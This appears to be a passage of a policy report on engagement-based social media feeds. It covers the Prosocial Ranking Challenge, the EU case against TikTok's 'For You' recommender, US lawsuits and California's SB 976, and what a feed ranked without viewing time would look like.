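The largest test of such ideas on people's own feeds is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a competition to design better ranking algorithms. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report on 9,386 Americans who used a browser extension that changed their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds between September 2024 and February 2025. The researchers randomly assigned them to the platforms' usual ranking or to one of five alternatives, three from the competition and two chosen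 by the team.

| Alternative | What it did | Effect on affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Promoted posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and demoted insults, attacks and moral outrage | Fell by 0.042 standard deviations |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of each party | Not significant |
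| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones predicted to appeal to both parties | Not significant |
| Add News | Added news from credible and politically varied sources | Fell by 0.044 standard deviations |

Polarisation fell by an average of 0.027 standard deviations across all five. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-point scale, partly because they felt less warmly towards their own. The change is roughly similar in size to the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found on X, although that figure covered only feelings about the other party.

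The result may be due to chance. The researchers tested ten main outcomes, and if none had changed and the tests were independent, there would still be a 40 per cent chance of at least one result this strong. The result is more credible because all five alternatives had effects in the same direction. The effect might be larger if a platform made the change itself, because the extension could not alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their browsing, or give creators a reason to post differently.

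Diverse Approval comes closest to ranking for cross-party approval, but it used a language model to guess which posts average Republicans and average Democrats would both find valuable, interesting and engaging, rather than using real approval. Its effect on polarisation was too small to distinguish from zero, and people spent significantly less time on X. This is weak evidence against bridging in general, because a platform with data on what its users actually liked might choose better posts.

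The other four alternatives appeared to increase time on X. Across all five, people spent 0.32 minutes a day longer on X, 0.37 minutes less on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit. Stray and colleagues conclude that a less polarising feed need not reduce use of a platform much, and can even increase it.

But participants also reported slightly worse experiences on social media, by 0.038 standard deviations. The decline came mainly from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which may have replaced posts people valued or shown them things they found unpleasant. Add News was one of the two alternatives that significantly reduced polarisation, but a platform that ranked only by users' satisfaction would probably have rejected it. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic reduced polarisation by almost as much without a significant decline in people's experiences, so reducing polarisation does not always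 conflict with satisfying users.

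## What are courts and regulators asking platforms to change?

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission told TikTok to redesign its "For You" feed or risk a fine. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a loop in which the more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of it the feed recommends. The Commission considers this harmful when the videos concern sadness, isolation or body image, especially for minors and vulnerable adults. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials told journalists that, to their knowledge, no regulator anywhere had taken such action against an engagement-based recommender before.

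The Commission's preliminary view is that TikTok's algorithm gives more weight to how long people watch than to their requests to see less of something, according to SCL, a British association for technology lawyers. A teenager who taps "not interested" on one dieting video and then watches the next to the end may therefore get more of them. The Commission said TikTok could, for example, rely more on explicit preferences, make its controls easier to use and test the algorithm regularly. TikTok could also "disable viewing time as an indicator to recommend content", as quoted in Engadget's *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules*.

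Investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design, and obtained internal TikTok documents. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips, because their concern was repetition. They concluded that TikTok's attempts to vary the feed did too little, that refreshing it helped only briefly, and that marking videos "not interested" stopped working after a while. An official said the case focused on mental health because the evidence was strongest there, according to Világgazdaság's *Nyúlüregbe ránt a TikTok* (2026).

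The Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms cannot game them. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the tests compared the feed's response to dieting videos with its response to harmless subjects.

### A duty to look for risks

The Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including their recommenders, at least once a year. They must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce those risks. The Commission can therefore find a breach without proving that TikTok made any particular person ill. It alleges that TikTok's safeguards don't work and that the company failed to analyse the risk properly, although its own assessments had identified some of the problems.

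In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (February 2026), the European Commission had already objected to the app's infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications, as well as its recommender. It alleged that TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. The Commission suggested phasing out infinite scroll and adding effective breaks, including at night. It also judged TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss, although the limits that Allcott and colleagues tested reduced use.

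A TikTok spokesperson called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In November the company called the Commission's claims "fundamentally inaccurate" and said that users have direct control over what they see (Boston 25 News, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). It also said that it proactively deletes videos promoting eating disorders or self-harm and offers a feed without personalisation (Deutschlandfunk, 2026, *Suchtgefahr*).

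Deleting forbidden videos doesn't address a complaint about permitted ones. An official told Politico that only 0.2 per cent of TikTok's users choose the alternative feed. The rest may prefer personalisation, or few may look for the setting, since most people leave ranking controls alone.

If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine the company up to 6 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover. ByteDance reportedly hoped for sales of as much as $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum at about $11 billion. *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that earlier fines under the Act were far below the maximum. The Commission says it aims to fix the problem rather than punish the company. The procedure has no fixed deadlines.

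By late November the Commission had accused TikTok of breaking EU rules five times without fining it, according to a Politico count cited in Infobae's *La Unión Europea acusó a TikTok de empujar a sus usuarios* (2026). TikTok can still offer binding commitments, as it did in December 2025 to close an advertising case. In September, after 52 members of the European Parliament complained that American courts were moving faster, a Commission spokesperson dismissed the idea of settling with Meta or TikTok for "just one or two safety measures" (Eunews, 2026).

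In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, Lisa Dittmer (2026) blames the delay on the Act itself, because it leaves regulators to prove that a company has failed without first setting clear standards. She wants binding rules on design and wants companies to have to prove that they comply. The Commission's proposed KIDS Act would partly do this for children by prohibiting platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to them. The word "solely" matters because a ranking formula with one small term for stated interests would no longer rely on engagement alone.

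The Act also lets researchers collect data that is already public on a platform, and approved researchers can apply through a national regulator for internal data they need to study systemic risks. Access to public data has worked badly, and in October 2025 the Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok over it. Internal data would be more useful for this report's questions, because public posts don't show what the feed offered each person or how long they watched.

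### The Los Angeles verdict

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million in the trial where Goodrow defended YouTube's billion-hour target. The plaintiff argued that she became addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a minor, and that endless scrolling, recommendations and notifications contributed to her mental and emotional harm. According to Legal Reader's *Judge Refuses New Trial for Meta, Google Case*, the companies pointed to their parental controls and screen-time tools, and argued that many things besides design influence how people behave online.

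In June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl denied Google and Meta a new trial in a youth social media addiction case, according to CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case*. The companies had relied on Section 230, a federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Kuhl ruled that the law does not cover a company's own design choices, and noted that jurors were repeatedly told to disregard content. She found "substantial evidence" that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff regardless of what she saw there. Google plans to appeal, and Meta expects a higher court to overturn the ruling.

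A negligence verdict decides whether the company failed to take reasonable care and whether that failure was a substantial factor in one plaintiff's injury. Jurors need only think this more likely than not, and in a Californian civil trial nine of the twelve can reach a verdict. A judge can uphold the verdict without being convinced by it if there is "substantial evidence" for it, meaning evidence that a reasonable jury could rely on.

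Such a verdict can differ from the results of a population study without either being wrong. Suppose heavy use of an app raised the number of depressed teenagers from 10 in 100 to 15 in 100. That would be a serious public health problem, but the app would have caused only five of the 15 cases. With no other evidence, a jury would have to conclude that there was a one in three chance the app caused any one plaintiff's depression, and find for the company. A plaintiff with good records of her own life might win even if the app did most people no harm. The Los Angeles verdict therefore doesn't measure how many users the platforms harm. It also doesn't separate the effect of the ranking from those of notifications and scrolling, or show that ranking by something other than watch time would have spared the plaintiff.

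The verdict matters mainly because more than 3,300 similar claims against Meta, Google, Snap and ByteDance are pending in California's state courts, and another 2,400 in federal court. In August a federal appeals court rejected Meta's attempt to stop the federal litigation, holding that Section 230 can be a defence to liability but does not give immunity from being sued (Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*).

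### The case against design liability

Critics of these lawsuits can argue that nobody can judge a recommender without considering content, because choosing content is all it does. A teenager would not stay up at night watching an endless feed of videos she found dull. Jurors cannot tell a harmful recommendation from a good one if they must disregard what she watched. But if they may consider it, the case becomes a complaint about other people's speech, which Section 230 and the First Amendment were meant to protect.

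Trials also give jurors a lopsided view of a design's harms and benefits. Jurors hear at length from someone who was harmed, but not from people who learned a trade from the same feed or found others with the same illness. They then apply a standard that nobody could have looked up in advance. If all 3,300 state cases ended in awards of $6 million each, the total would be almost $20 billion, so companies might settle or withdraw useful features regardless of the scientific evidence.

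In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted a similar argument that parts of another Californian children's law were too vague, because companies could not tell whether effects such as "sleep loss, distraction, or hurt feelings" counted as a material detriment. *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* (Johnson, 2026) describes the ruling. Johnson advises Common Sense Media, a charity that supports such laws.

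The argument is weaker when applied to features that work the same way whatever is playing. A notification at three in the morning can wake a child whether it advertises a physics lecture or a fight, and courts have long asked juries whether a product's design was reasonable. The argument is much stronger when applied to ranking by watch time. The Commission's case against TikTok explicitly depends on what the videos are about, since a run of cooking clips would not raise the same objection. A similar claim would be hard to put before American jurors who had to ignore content.

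### California's law on feeds for minors

California has tried to avoid this problem by restricting personalisation for minors regardless of what the content is about. Its Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976) bars platforms from giving minors feeds based on their past behaviour unless a parent verifiably consents. It also limits a minor's default feed to an hour a day and, from 2027, requires platforms to assess whether each user is a minor.

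The Ninth Circuit upheld California's addictive-feeds law in September 2025 against a challenge from NetChoice, a trade association. Meta, TikTok and YouTube then asked a federal court to block key parts of the law while they pursued their own case. Judge Edward Davila refused on 5 August 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*).

The companies relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court ruling that treated a platform's decisions about what to allow as protected expression. They argued that choosing what to put at the top of a feed is speech, just as a newspaper editor's choice of front page is. Davila accepted that moderation can be expressive, because a platform that bans self-harm videos is making a value judgement. But he called a personalised feed "merely a mirror" of users' perceived interests. He reasoned that a platform shows someone cat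 videos because it predicts that they will watch, not because the company favours the content.

This is a fairly good description of a system that ranks only by predicted watch time, but few large platforms now use one. YouTube and Facebook also use quality scores, which reflect the company's own judgement. These scores enter the same ranking as the predictions, so a court would struggle to separate the company's editorial judgement from its response to users' behaviour. Davila's reasoning would also give a platform more protection the more it ranked by its own values, and the least if it only maximised watch time.

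The companies soon tried again to block the law, with Meta arguing that the restrictions would make Facebook and Instagram "unrecognizable" (MediaPost, *Social Platforms Make New Push To Block Law Restricting Recommendations*, 2026). On 21 August the court again refused (Field, *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*, 2026). These rulings concern only whether California may enforce the law while the case continues, not whether it will make teenagers better off. In November, Google, Meta and TikTok sued over a separate Californian law that keeps users under 16 away from "addictive features".

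| Measure | Whom it covers | What happens to the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's suggestions to TikTok | All users in the EU | Explicit choices count for more and viewing time no longer counts |
| Proposed KIDS Act | Children in the EU | Engagement can't be the only basis for recommendations |
| SB 976 | Minors in California without a parent's consent | Past behaviour no longer shapes it |
| Los Angeles verdict | One plaintiff | The award is money, though the threat of more may prompt changes |

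### What would a feed without viewing time rank on?

Recommenders use viewing time as evidence of what a user likes, and often also as the quantity they try to increase. A platform could end one use and keep the other. TikTok could stop using a teenager's viewing times to infer her interests but still rank videos by how long people with similar likes tend to watch them. To remove viewing time from the feed altogether, it would have to end both uses.

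An invented example illustrates the Commission's complaint. A feed gives a video 1 point for each expected second of viewing and 200 for a like, and subtracts 500 for a tap on "not interested". A teenager would probably watch a dieting video for 40 seconds, with a 2 per cent chance of liking it and a 3 per cent chance of tapping "not interested". She would probably watch a cooking video for 12 seconds, with a 5 per cent chance of liking it and a 0.5 per cent chance of tapping "not interested". The dieting video scores 29 points and the cooking video 19.5, so the feed ranks the dieting video first even though she is six times as likely to reject it.

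| Ranking rule | Dieting video | Cooking video |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 40 + 4 − 15 = 29 | 12 + 10 − 2.5 = 19.5 |
| Viewing time removed | 4 − 15 = −11 | 10 − 2.5 = 7.5 |
| Viewing time replaced by 60 points for finishing the video | 42 + 4 − 15 = 31 | 12 + 10 − 2.5 = 19.5 |
| Viewing time kept, "not interested" costs 1,000 | 40 + 4 − 30 = 14 | 12 + 10 − 5 = 17 |

A platform could easily satisfy a rule that named only "viewing time" without changing the feed much. Removing viewing time puts the cooking video first. But if the platform rewards finished videos instead, and she has a 70 per cent chance of finishing the dieting video and a 20 per cent chance of finishing the cooking video, the dieting video comes first again. Many other signals also reveal viewing time. It is the time between two swipes, and replays and pauses reveal much of it too. Even a few yes-or-no signals about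 how long someone stayed are enough to estimate it, as in Kuaishou's tree-based method.

The last row shows a milder remedy, which is to double the penalty for "not interested". This also puts the cooking video first, and the feed still uses all its viewing-time data. But it would not help a teenager who never taps the button, and most people rarely tap it.

A strict rule would also deprive the system of most of its evidence. Someone who watches 200 videos in an evening, likes four and rejects one supplies 200 viewing times but only five explicit signals. The feed would have to rely more on searches, followed accounts, topics that users pick from a list, likes from similar users and overall popularity. It would learn a new user's tastes more slowly and might favour creators who are already well known. People who now reject a dull video by swiping past it would have to press a button for the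 rejection to count.

Surveys could supply better evidence, but the models that predict missing answers rely heavily on users' behaviour, including viewing time. If a regulator allowed the models to use this data, viewing time would still influence recommendations through the survey scores, but banning it would probably make the scores less accurate.

Explicit signals can also reinforce the loop that worries the Commission. The Commission includes liking as well as watching in that loop, and someone with an eating disorder may like dieting videos or ask for more of them. Relying on likes and comments would also encourage creators to seek those instead, as Facebook's 2018 change seems to have done. The proposal therefore looks most promising for people who watch things they would rather not see and are willing to say so.

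### How to find out whether users are better off

Regulators could use pairs of test accounts that differ only in how long they linger on dieting videos to check whether a platform had complied. If the two accounts' later feeds differed more than those of two accounts that had behaved identically, viewing time would still be affecting recommendations through some other signal. The test would not measure users' welfare.

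To learn how its feed affects users' welfare, a platform would have to randomly assign people to feeds that either use viewing time to rank videos or ignore it. Each kind of feed would be tested with explicit choices, such as "not interested", given either their present weight or much more. Comparing the four groups would show whether any benefit came from dropping viewing time or from giving explicit choices more weight. Researchers should follow people for at least six months, including those who stop using the app, and ask about sleep, body image and regret. They should also record use of other apps, because someone who leaves a duller TikTok feed for YouTube Shorts may gain nothing. To detect changes in what creators make, regulators could introduce the new feed in a few randomly chosen countries first.

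The researchers would need to decide beforehand which users they expected to benefit. Suppose the new feed improved well-being by 0.2 standard deviations, but only for the 2 per cent of users who are prone to harmful loops. The average gain across all users would be 0.004 standard deviations, and the study would need about a million people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. If the study recruited only from that 2 per cent, about 400 in each group would be enough.

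Recruiting vulnerable people for a trial raises an ethical problem that TikTok has already faced. The company withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects from a control group of about 10 per cent of its users, according to an internal review that Bloomberg obtained and Martin describes. The group included a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. We can't tell from his death what the feed contributed, but it is a reason to let independent monitors stop such a trial early, as they can in medicine. The control group's records may hold some of the best existing evidence on whether breaking up these runs of videos helps people. Approved researchers could try to obtain them under the Digital Services Act if the records cover European users.
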